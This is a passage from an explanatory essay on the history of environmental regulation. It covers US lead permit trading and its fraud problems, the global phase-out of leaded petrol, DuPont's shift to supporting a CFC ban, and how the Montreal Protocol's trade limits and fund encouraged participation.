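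The refineries are invented but the prices are realistic. Permits usually cost under 1 cent a gram before banking began and 2 to 5 cents afterwards. These figures are anecdotal, because the EPA never collected comprehensive data on prices.

Newell and Rogers report that traded permits covered about 7% of all lead in the summer of 1983 and more than 50% by the spring of 1987. Gorman and Solomon give much lower figures for 1985, with 15% of permits traded and another 35% banked, so the two accounts probably do not count the same thing. Much of the trading took place within companies. In *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*, Kerr and Maré (1998) studied 87 refineries in 1983 and 1984 and found that 67% of the lead rights they bought came from another refinery with the same owner. Small refineries without such a partner were less likely to trade. They had to find a seller, agree a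 price and check that the permits were genuine, and Kerr and Maré estimate that such obstacles reduced the possible gains from trading by 10 to 20%.

Refiners banked credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the 7.0 to 9.1 billion the EPA had forecast. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking saved over $225 million, and that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions compared with holding every refinery to the same limit. These estimates are rough because good price data are lacking.

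It is less clear whether trading also got more equipment built. Kerr and Newell followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that tighter limits led more of them to install isomerization units. Under trading, refineries that could replace lead cheaply were further ahead of the others in replacing it, as they should be in an efficient market. But a rigid limit might have led to more installations overall, because it would have forced Elm to build at once.

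### False permits and alcohol blenders

Trading also made cheating easier. A refinery's permits depended on how much leaded petrol it reported making, and it could sell them before the EPA had checked the report. Some refineries reported making petrol they never made, and others falsified their banked permits. A false permit could be sold several times before anyone noticed.

The EPA had not expected the alcohol blenders, which were mostly large service stations that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol. A station with 1,000 gallons containing 1,100 grams of lead could add 100 gallons of alcohol. A limit of 1.1 grams per gallon would then allow 1,210 grams of lead in its 1,100 gallons, so the station could sell permits for 110 grams without having removed any lead. This was legal and a cheap way to supply octane. But the EPA had planned for reports from about 250 refineries. By the beginning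 of 1985 it was also getting them from 300 blenders, and a year later from twice as many.

The blenders' reports contained so many mistakes that the EPA's computer system could not process them, and staff had to do it by hand. Government auditors sampled 374 reports in 1986 and found errors in 49% of those from blenders and 36% of those from refiners. Many were honest mistakes. Most violations came from many small refiners, rather than from a few large ones as the EPA had expected. The agency began auditing suspects in 1985, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million, compared with $17.8 million in all previous years combined.

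### The costs and benefits of the 1985 rule

The 1985 rule cut the limit by more than 90% in less than a year. The EPA justified the cut with an analysis by Schwartz and colleagues, who estimated its cost using a computer model of the American refining industry that found the cheapest way to meet demand. They ran the model with a limit of 1.1 grams and again with the lower limits, and took the difference in cost. In the model, refineries could also comply with the equipment they already had, except under very unlikely combinations of bad luck.

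The main results, in millions of 1983 dollars, were as follows.

| | 1985 | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | 223 | 600 | 358 |
| Adult blood pressure | 1,724 | 5,897 | 4,691 |
| Other exhaust pollutants | 0 | 222 | 248 |
| Car maintenance | 102 | 914 | 749 |
| Fuel economy | 35 | 187 | 164 |
| **Total benefits** | 2,084 | 7,821 | 6,211 |
| **Refining costs** | 96 | 608 | 441 |
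| **Net benefits** | 1,988 | 7,213 | 5,770 |
| **Net benefits without blood pressure** | 264 | 1,316 | 1,079 |

Blood pressure accounts for three-quarters of the benefits in 1986, mostly because the economists expected the rule to prevent about 5,000 deaths that year and valued each at $1 million. The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure studies because they had only just come out. Without the blood pressure benefits, the remaining benefits were still about three times the costs.

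The row for children is conservative. It includes $3,500 for each child whose blood lead the rule would bring below 25 µg/dL ($900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching). It leaves out lasting damage that neither could repair, and any benefit to children who were already below that level.

Savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion in 1986, well above the cost of refining, because lead compounds corrode exhaust systems and foul spark plugs. Drivers still needed a rule to get these savings because leaded petrol was 7 cents a gallon cheaper. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles to the gallon, buying leaded petrol saved $35 at the pump, while avoiding it saved only about $17 in maintenance.

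Schwartz and colleagues considered instead targeting drivers who put leaded petrol in cars that required unleaded. Annual inspections of the 100 million cars that would otherwise go uninspected would have cost about $650 million a year, more than removing the lead. Inspections would also not have reduced lead emissions from older cars that could legally use leaded petrol.

The EPA did not ban lead entirely at first, because some older engines relied on it to protect their valve seats, the surfaces against which the valves close. The risk to these engines was probably small, since the US Army had tried unleaded petrol in many kinds of vehicles in the mid-1970s and found no detectable increase in valve problems. The agency estimated that a ban in 1988 would cost another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 to $635 million, but it preferred to wait. The ban took effect in January 1996, when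 almost no leaded petrol was left.

### How much the limits contributed

Lead use would have fallen even without limits, because cars with converters were replacing older ones. Drawing on an internal EPA report, Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the fall between 1979 and 1988, or over half a million tons of lead, to the limits and the other 64% to the replacement of cars. By 1981 the two together had cut lead use to a level that car replacement alone would not have reached until about 1987.

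The 64% was still due to regulation. People would have bought new cars anyway, but those cars ran on unleaded petrol because carmakers had to meet an emissions law. Tying the change to new cars spared drivers the cost of scrapping or altering the cars they had, but it was slow and would have been incomplete. Schwartz and colleagues expected that without a tighter limit, leaded petrol would never fall below 20% of the fuel sold, because misfueling was getting worse.

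### The rest of the world

By the late 1990s the technology for replacing leaded petrol already existed, but officials in countries that still used it were often unsure how to proceed. The EPA's 1999 guide lists misconceptions that held them back. One was that older engines would be damaged without lead. Another was that only cars with catalytic converters could use unleaded petrol, which would have made the change pointless in a country with few new cars. In fact, cars without converters can use it too. The guide notes that organizations with an interest in selling leaded petrol had encouraged some of these beliefs.

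Sub-Saharan African countries coordinated their phase-out of leaded petrol. At a conference in Dakar in June 2001, 25 countries agreed with the oil industry and international agencies to eliminate it by the end of 2005, according to Pure Earth's *Senegal*. Pick-upau's *Sub Saharan Africa Celebrates* reports that in 2002 only Sudan, out of 49 countries in the region, had fully switched to unleaded petrol. EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007) records that all 49 had stopped refining and importing leaded petrol by the deadline.

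The partnership named in that title began at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in 2002. UNEP ran its office, the EPA was among its largest funders, and the oil industry's environmental association was a founding member, according to Ipieca's *The global end of leaded petrol*. It trained officials, held regional workshops and paid for publicity, but had no power to give orders. In Ghana it helped publicize tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood, which UNEP credits with strengthening the government's resolve. It also published maps of the countries that still used leaded petrol, and governments disliked falling behind their neighbors.

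EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011) reports that the lead campaign had cost about $6 million by 2011 and that drivers were paying at most 1 or 2 cents more per liter. The evaluation, written by consultants, assumes that the campaign worked, so it cannot show how many countries would have switched anyway. According to the evaluation, the campaign was easier because the health evidence was strong, other countries had decades of experience with unleaded petrol, and most of the people involved had much to gain and little to lose.

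Innospec, a British additive maker formerly called Associated Octel, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to win contracts, including some for tetraethyl lead. It was fined $12.7 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial* (2014). British prosecutors concluded that the bribes had significantly prolonged the sale of leaded petrol in Indonesia against the Indonesian government's wishes. Courts later sentenced four former executives over bribes paid in Indonesia and Iraq between 2002 and 2008. Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives* reports that three of them went to prison, for between 18 months and four years.

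By January 2011 only six countries still used leaded petrol. Atieno, a journalist at ScienceAfrica, lists Iraq, Yemen, Myanmar, North Korea, Afghanistan and Algeria among the slowest to give it up. Algeria's filling stations stopped selling it in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

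## Why CFC producers came to support a ban

Some American refiners defended limits on lead in gasoline once they had paid for the equipment to meet them. DuPont, by contrast, called for limits on the CFCs it made in 1986, before it had anything ready to replace them in most refrigerators and car air conditioners. It had opposed such limits for the previous twelve years.

### From opposition to a phase-out

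In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After 1974 it asked for more time to study the science and warned that rules would be expensive. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. These figures covered everything that depended on CFCs, so they didn't show what replacing the chemicals would cost.

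Customers began turning away from CFCs before the federal government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays. Most European governments refused to do the same, so producers such as Britain's ICI kept their spray-can customers. DuPont and its US competitors lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

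Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to resist the EPA's plan for wider controls. When that threat faded, DuPont dropped the research.

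Joe Steed, environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland began the company's internal review in June 1986. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont persuaded the Alliance to support international limits too, and announced its own change of policy that September, after the Alliance had made its support public.

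DuPont still wanted 20 to 30 years to move to other chemicals, while the EPA wanted ten. Even when DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it said the science did not justify an immediate cut. On 15 March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont's McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It had revived its research on substitutes in 1986, and now committed over $30 million to it for 1988 and over $45 million for 1989, more than any other company.

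### Why a more expensive product was a better business

CFCs had become a poor business by then. After losing the spray-can market, American producers had more capacity than they could use, and for over a decade their prices rose no faster than inflation. DuPont had to give large customers discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types.

The substitutes needed complicated processes and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large firms could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. A team of experts working for the EPA in 1987 was more optimistic, and thought the substitutes would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives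 and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Andersen, who devised the team for the EPA, had been hired to make the case that replacing CFCs was feasible.

Suppose a refrigerator needs 200 grams of refrigerant. That costs 30 cents at $1.50 a kilogram, and $3 at ten times the price. Hardly anyone would notice an extra $2.70 on an appliance that sells for hundreds of dollars. But a manufacturer making a million refrigerators a year would pay $2.7 million more, and its customers would get no benefit they would notice. Competitors could keep using CFCs and save the money. Richard Heckert, a former DuPont chairman, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A ban on CFCs would remove this disadvantage, because every manufacturer would face the same small increase and could pass it on.

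Producers could also earn more while selling less. A company that sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram takes in $150 million. If its customers find ways to use less and it sells only 30,000 tonnes of substitutes at $10 a kilogram, it takes in $300 million. Its costs rise too, but it has fewer competitors to push down the price.

Even a limit on CFC production, without a ban, would help create a market for substitutes. Appliance makers planning to expand would not want to depend on a chemical that might run short, so they would start looking for a replacement.

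### What the evidence supports

Maxwell and Briscoe regard commercial gain as central to DuPont's decision. Prices and profit margins support this view, as does the behavior of Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer. Hoechst was moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialty ones, and CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its sales. In 1989 it promised to stop making them by 1995, and it stopped a year early, before any other chemical company. But commercial gain cannot by itself explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986. CFCs had been only modestly profitable since the late 1970s, yet DuPont had abandoned its research into substitutes in the early 1980s. It also needed a reason to think governments would create a market for them.

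CFC producers came to support a ban when they did partly because they feared rules that applied only in the United States. In 1986 EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had already lost customers to an American ban while European companies kept theirs. It supported the treaty only after US officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage, and it preferred the treaty's compromises to a faster phase-out at home.

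DuPont attributed its position to scientific evidence. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company manager Glas wrote that the position had developed with the best available scientific information. Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the March 1988 decision. Bedsole may well have been right, since DuPont had been preparing to move to substitutes for nearly two years. The new ozone measurements probably explain why DuPont acted that month, because they made stricter rules likely.

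The scientific findings explain less about why DuPont wanted to lead. Falkner points out that most industries using CFCs knew of the same findings and still defended the treaty's existing limits. The 1986 review also used models and assumptions much like those in a World Meteorological Organization report from a year earlier, which any producer could read. Yet the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

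The dates of the CFC patents count against the claim that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were expiring. General Motors patented CFCs around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic ones had expired decades before DuPont supported a ban. DuPont officials also denied that expiring patents had influenced them. Some people who rejected the ozone science went further and claimed that producers had invented the whole problem to sell substitutes.

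The other version is that DuPont may have hoped to use patents on the substitutes to take business from its competitors, as Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) suggest in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. European producers were similarly suspicious in 1986, fearing that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the idea of a breakthrough by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes, and comparing them with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. After the treaty, the number rose by about 135% or 400%, depending on the method of comparison. A company that had been hiding a finished invention would have hurried to patent it before a competitor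 did, once the treaty created a market. Dugoua instead found a gradual increase that became statistically significant in 1989. DuPont could still expect to profit from future patents, but this commercial motive does not require the company to have been hiding an invention.

### How companies found and tested substitutes

A drop-in substitute had to cool as well as a CFC at similar pressures, without catching fire, poisoning people or damaging the equipment. Chemists therefore looked first at close relatives of CFCs. Replacing some of the chlorine with hydrogen gives an HCFC, most of which breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. Removing all the chlorine gives an HFC. But according to Falkner, making a molecule safer for ozone often made it more toxic or less versatile.

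HCFC-22 was the quickest option because companies already made it for home air conditioners and the 1987 treaty did not restrict it. DuPont was counting on HFC-134a for refrigerators and cars. Dugoua explains that chemists had known about molecules like these for decades but did not know enough about how toxic they were, how they would perform in machines or how they would affect the environment.

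DuPont expected the safety tests on HFC-134a to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (March 1988). Steed warned that a slight change to a molecule could make it much more toxic. The company had recently begun a two-year animal test of a promising electronics solvent, but before the test ended, DuPont's biologists advised managers not to count on the chemical because it had proved highly toxic.

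Every producer needed such tests, and none would gain much by repeating another's. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up two joint programs. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicology Testing studied whether the new chemicals were poisonous. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study examined what happened to them in the atmosphere and how they affected the environment. Andersen and colleagues argue that sharing the work also helped persuade regulators, because the companies could choose respected scientists and present one set of results.

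The companies still competed to manufacture the replacement chemicals. In 1988, producers did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. Carmakers had encouraged this investment by jointly promising to adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, although regulators had not yet approved it. The carmakers had to check which lubricants and other materials would work with HFC-134a, so cars already on the road could not simply switch to it.

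### Users that did not wait

DuPont expected makers of sprays and some foams to switch to other kinds of products, but hoped to sell new chemicals to most of its remaining customers. Some of those customers found they didn't need the new chemicals.

Sprays were the easiest products to convert. American manufacturers had switched in the 1970s to hydrocarbons such as butane, or to pumps, sticks and roll-ons that needed no propellant. European manufacturers first hoped to use HCFC-22 because it required few changes. Then Johnson Wax and others began advertising "ozone friendly" cans, and within about two years of the Montreal Protocol the European industry had turned to hydrocarbons. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so factories had to install safety equipment, but they cost less than CFCs or HCFCs. UNEP put the savings at $85,000 to $1 million a year for each conversion. In Mexico, the new cans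 were so much lighter that customers thought they had leaked, and the government ran advertisements to explain the difference.

Makers of **foam food packaging** used a drop-in substitute at first. In 1988, when children and environmental groups were campaigning against McDonald's foam boxes, the manufacturers agreed to stop using CFCs within a year. They were then making about a third of their food-service foam with CFCs, according to the EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*. Many moved to HCFC-22. UNEP estimated that the change required an investment of $50,000 to $150,000 and left running costs the same.

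CFCs proved easier to replace in **electronics** than expected. Manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering, and producers had warned that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and the chemical company Petroferm announced that a solvent derived from plants could clean the boards instead. Other firms cleaned with water, or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The change in soldering was partly inspired by Ford engineers in São Paulo, who had developed a less corrosive soldering material from local plants. The military dropped its requirement, and AT&T stopped using CFCs in 1993, a year before its own deadline.

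World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Falkner attributes this speed partly to the fact that the industry using the solvent was used to changing its production methods and had weak ties to the chemical companies. The solvent also made up a tiny part of a finished product's cost. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe why the industry had not waited for DuPont: "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

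Makers of refrigeration and air conditioning equipment were the slowest to move away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Use in their machines rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. The manufacturers had technical problems to solve, but they also worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a substitute. They adopted HCFC-22 first and HFC-134a later.

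Greenpeace showed that refrigerator manufacturers had an alternative to HFC-134a. In 1992 it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, an East German manufacturer close to bankruptcy, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Larger German companies campaigned against the design until customers began to favor it. By 1996, hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market, a serious loss for Hoechst, which had been expanding its production of HFC-134a. In the United States, safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, and American manufacturers had already committed to HFC-134a. Large commercial systems in most countries also continued to use HCFCs and HFCs.

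Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017, fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting substances in only 15% of uses. In the other 85%, people had adopted a different technology, prevented leaks or given up the product. DuPont therefore got a smaller market for substitutes than it might have hoped. It had planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but Congress limited those too in 1990.

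Congress also taxed CFCs. The tax was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and 1991, about twice the price of the product, according to New Rules Project's *US domestic phaseout of CFC's*. The tax made substitutes more competitive, but it kept producers from keeping all of the increase in CFC prices as supplies shrank.

### Forecasts and actual costs

According to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified in January 1990 that bringing the American CFC phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The following year, its executives encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then set the deadline at the end of 1995, six months earlier than the date DuPont had warned against. Maxwell and Briscoe found that demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell faster than DuPont had expected and that the high price of substitutes did not become a major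 problem.

Other cost forecasts differed widely. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated that a complete phase-out would cost about $2 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. It assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs and HFCs three times as much. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic of the ban, predicted a cost of $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years, or at least $4.5 billion a year, for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

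Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, checked two earlier sets of cost forecasts against market prices. As the government restricted CFCs, their price rose, and users had a reason to cut their use wherever doing so cost less than buying more. The market price therefore roughly matches the cost of avoiding the last kilogram that users cut. Judged against these prices, the forecasts that the research organization RAND made in May 1986, before the treaty, greatly overestimated the cost of avoiding CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly underestimated it for CFC-113. The electronics industry, which used CFC-113, moved quickly even though the change was no cheaper than expected.

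The EPA's August 1988 cost estimates, by contrast, were generally too low, partly because governments later brought the deadlines forward. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) notes that the higher of the EPA's two scenarios was close to the actual cost of the cuts of about 50% in 1990 and 1991. These comparisons cover the cost of the last kilogram avoided, not the total cost of the phase-out.

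In 1989, a panel of economists warned in a UNEP publication that estimates based on existing technology might be too high, because new options were appearing so quickly. The warning was right about circuit boards and spray cans, but it was less help to people who wanted to keep their existing CFC equipment working. Garages, for example, had routinely let leftover refrigerant escape when they serviced car air conditioners, because CFCs were so cheap. Once carmakers and the EPA had agreed on machines to capture and clean the refrigerant, sales of the machines passed $2 billion within a year.

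## How the Montreal Protocol kept countries from staying out

DuPont wanted a treaty partly because an American law alone would have cost it customers, who could have switched to European producers. But a treaty could create the same problem on a larger scale. If most governments ended CFC production, a country that stayed out could take over the business. It would also get the same protection from ultraviolet light as the countries that had stopped, since nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of the ozone layer. Economists call this free riding. There is no world government to make countries join a treaty, and members of the Montreal Protocol may leave on a year's notice after their first four years under its limits. The negotiators therefore had to make membership worth more than staying out.

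### Limits and how governments tightened them

Under the original *Montreal Protocol*, signed in September 1987, each industrialized country's limits depended on how much it had produced and consumed in 1986. That year was already over, so no government could get a larger allowance by raising production before the treaty took effect. The negotiators made an exception for factories already planned and under construction, which suited the Soviet Union.

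The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It set one limit for the five CFCs together, weighting each by the damage it does to ozone. CFC-113 counted as 0.8 of CFC-11, so a country got as much credit for cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-113 as for cutting 80 tonnes of CFC-11. It could begin with whichever was easier to replace.

The first schedule stopped at a cut of half. Governments tightened it in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992.

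| Meeting | Limit on the five CFCs in industrialized countries, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Two rules made such quick changes possible. The first required governments to have expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. The panels delivered their first reports early, in 1989. The technology panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, concluded that the world could cut the five chemicals by at least 95% by 2000.

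The second rule let members tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty without every parliament having to ratify the change. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided those countries accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Six months after formal notice, the decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it. In London the members replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and industrialized countries, so the biggest users could no longer block a change by themselves.

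Adding a chemical was harder because it required an amendment that each country had to ratify. The London amendment added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Copenhagen amendment added the pesticide methyl bromide and HCFCs, and gave industrialized countries until 2030 to finish phasing out HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) collects the rules in force after the London and Copenhagen meetings.

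### Trade with outsiders

From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to those countries either. The treaty's definition of consumption also discouraged such exports. Consumption was production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-members were not subtracted. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to another member was counted as consuming 80. If it exported the 20 tonnes to a non-member, it was counted as consuming 100, so the sale used up part of its own allowance.

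The members then extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and insulation boards. They also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a clean circuit board which solvent the factory used.

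The treaty text published by UNEP exempts non-members from the trade limits if they comply fully with the controls and submit their data. Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations does not recognize it as a state, adopted the controls to protect its exports. The same text treats a member as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that ratified the 1987 treaty but not the London amendment could therefore lose its trade in the solvents that amendment covered.

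### More time and money for developing countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay every step by ten years. This was a large concession. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in 1987. If both had reached that limit, they would have used some 560,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world produced in 1986.

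China and India did not join at first. They had done little to deplete the ozone layer, and their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but this only postponed the cost of substitutes.

At the London meeting, industrialized countries agreed to pay into a new Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991 with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties also acknowledged in the amended treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether they received the money and technology.

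The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of avoiding the banned chemicals. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line, which would cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.4 million without them. The Fund would pay the $400,000 difference, and the factory would pay the $1 million it would have spent anyway. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, an Executive Committee manages the Fund, while three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee.

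### Barrett's explanation

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Strict penalties for members achieve little if a country can avoid them by never joining.

This example follows Barrett's reasoning but uses invented numbers. Ten identical countries use CFCs. A country that joins the treaty and gives them up loses 6 by doing so, but brings a health benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. With trade limits, each member also loses 1 for every country outside the treaty, and each outsider loses 1 for every member. The table shows one country's payoff from joining or staying out, depending on what the other nine have done.

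| Other countries that have joined | No trade limits: join | No trade limits: stay out | Trade limits: join | Trade limits: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Without trade limits, a country always does better by 4 if it stays out, because it saves the cost of 6 and loses only the benefit of 2 that it would get from its own participation. Every country has the same incentive, so none joins and each gets zero, although each would get 14 if all joined. The actual temptation to stay out is even stronger, because this example leaves out the CFC business that an outsider could win.

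With trade limits, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined. By then, so few countries are left for an outsider to trade with that it loses more than it saves by staying out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which reports Barrett's views, describes the same tipping point in the refrigerant market, where outsiders had fewer customers as more countries signed.

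But with trade limits, the first country to join loses 13 instead of 4. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. The countries may therefore all end up in the treaty or all outside it.

The Montreal negotiators dealt with this by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. In the example, suppose the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it. The early ones then risk nothing, because they have no obligations until it does. If seven have ratified, the eighth gets 8 by joining and zero by letting the treaty fail. Enough countries ratified the real treaty for it to start on 1 January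 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

Payments lower the tipping point. If the other countries gave a hesitant country 4 toward its cost of 6, it would be better off joining once five others had joined, instead of seven.

Trade limits also work only if countries believe members will apply them, but in the example each member loses something by shutting out an outsider. Barrett (2008) warned that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy for similar reasons. The threat was easier to believe with CFCs. Manufacturers in member countries had to buy more expensive substitutes, so they had good reason to want their governments to keep out competitors' CFC refrigerators. The ban also covered a short list of products, whereas making almost anything releases some carbon dioxide.

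### Whether cooperation was easy anyway

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others have offered a simpler explanation, that giving up CFCs was cheap and the health benefits were enormous. In a 1988 analysis, the EPA estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the EPA expected a benefit of almost $1.4 trillion for the same cost. In Barrett's terms, the country's own benefit was larger than its cost, so it had no reason to free ride.

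These figures are rough and depend heavily on how the agency valued deaths many decades away. But the ratio for acting alone was more than 60 to 1, so the conclusion would hold even with very large errors. It helps explain why the richest users wanted a treaty.

This doesn't explain why the rest of the world joined. The EPA also expected that if only the United States acted, other countries' emissions would still destroy about half of the ozone by 2100. In many of those countries, people had lower incomes and more urgent health problems, and in much of Asia and Africa their skin was less prone to cancer from sunlight. China and India had the same scientific evidence in 1989 as in 1991, but they joined only after the London agreement offered money. Trade limits may also have influenced them, since the ban on products was approaching at the same time.

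South Korea is a cleaner test of the trade restrictions, because it joined in 1992 without money from the Fund. Its manufacturers exported cars and refrigerators to members, and the ban on products containing CFCs would have closed those markets. Taiwan's decision to follow the rules without being a member also suggests that the restrictions mattered. Two exporting economies are a small sample, but low costs alone would not explain why they accepted the protocol's limits just as the trade rules began to take effect.

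In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) compares Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no trade limits. Barrett credits Montreal's success to credible sanctions, good enforcement and a clear goal, and notes that Montreal did more than Kyoto to reduce greenhouse gases, since CFCs also warm the climate. The comparison is weaker evidence for Montreal's rules than it looks, because cutting fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs, and Kyoto might have failed even with those rules.

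The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Suppose that seven of the ten countries in the example had costs below 2. Those seven would join for their own benefit, and trade limits would then make joining worthwhile for the other three, even at a cost of 6. Low costs and large benefits could explain why the first countries joined, and trade limits and payments could explain why the rest followed.

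### Compliance and results

Member countries report their own production and trade. If a country misses a target, a committee of ten members first looks for the reason and a way to get the country back on track. The full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's privileges, including its right to trade as a member. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. The other members restricted its exports, and donor countries paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

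All 198 possible parties, including the European Union, have ratified the treaty. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The Multilateral Fund had approved roughly $4 billion for projects by the early 2020s. At the rate the National Academies estimated, the United States alone would spend about that much on its phase-out in two years.

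The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Fund's work, but the Fund's budget has not grown enough to match. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 and $1.69 billion from 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. At the same meeting they failed to agree on how to run new air-monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Monitoring matters because members might report falsely or not know what their own factories are doing, and air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 emissions in the 2010s.

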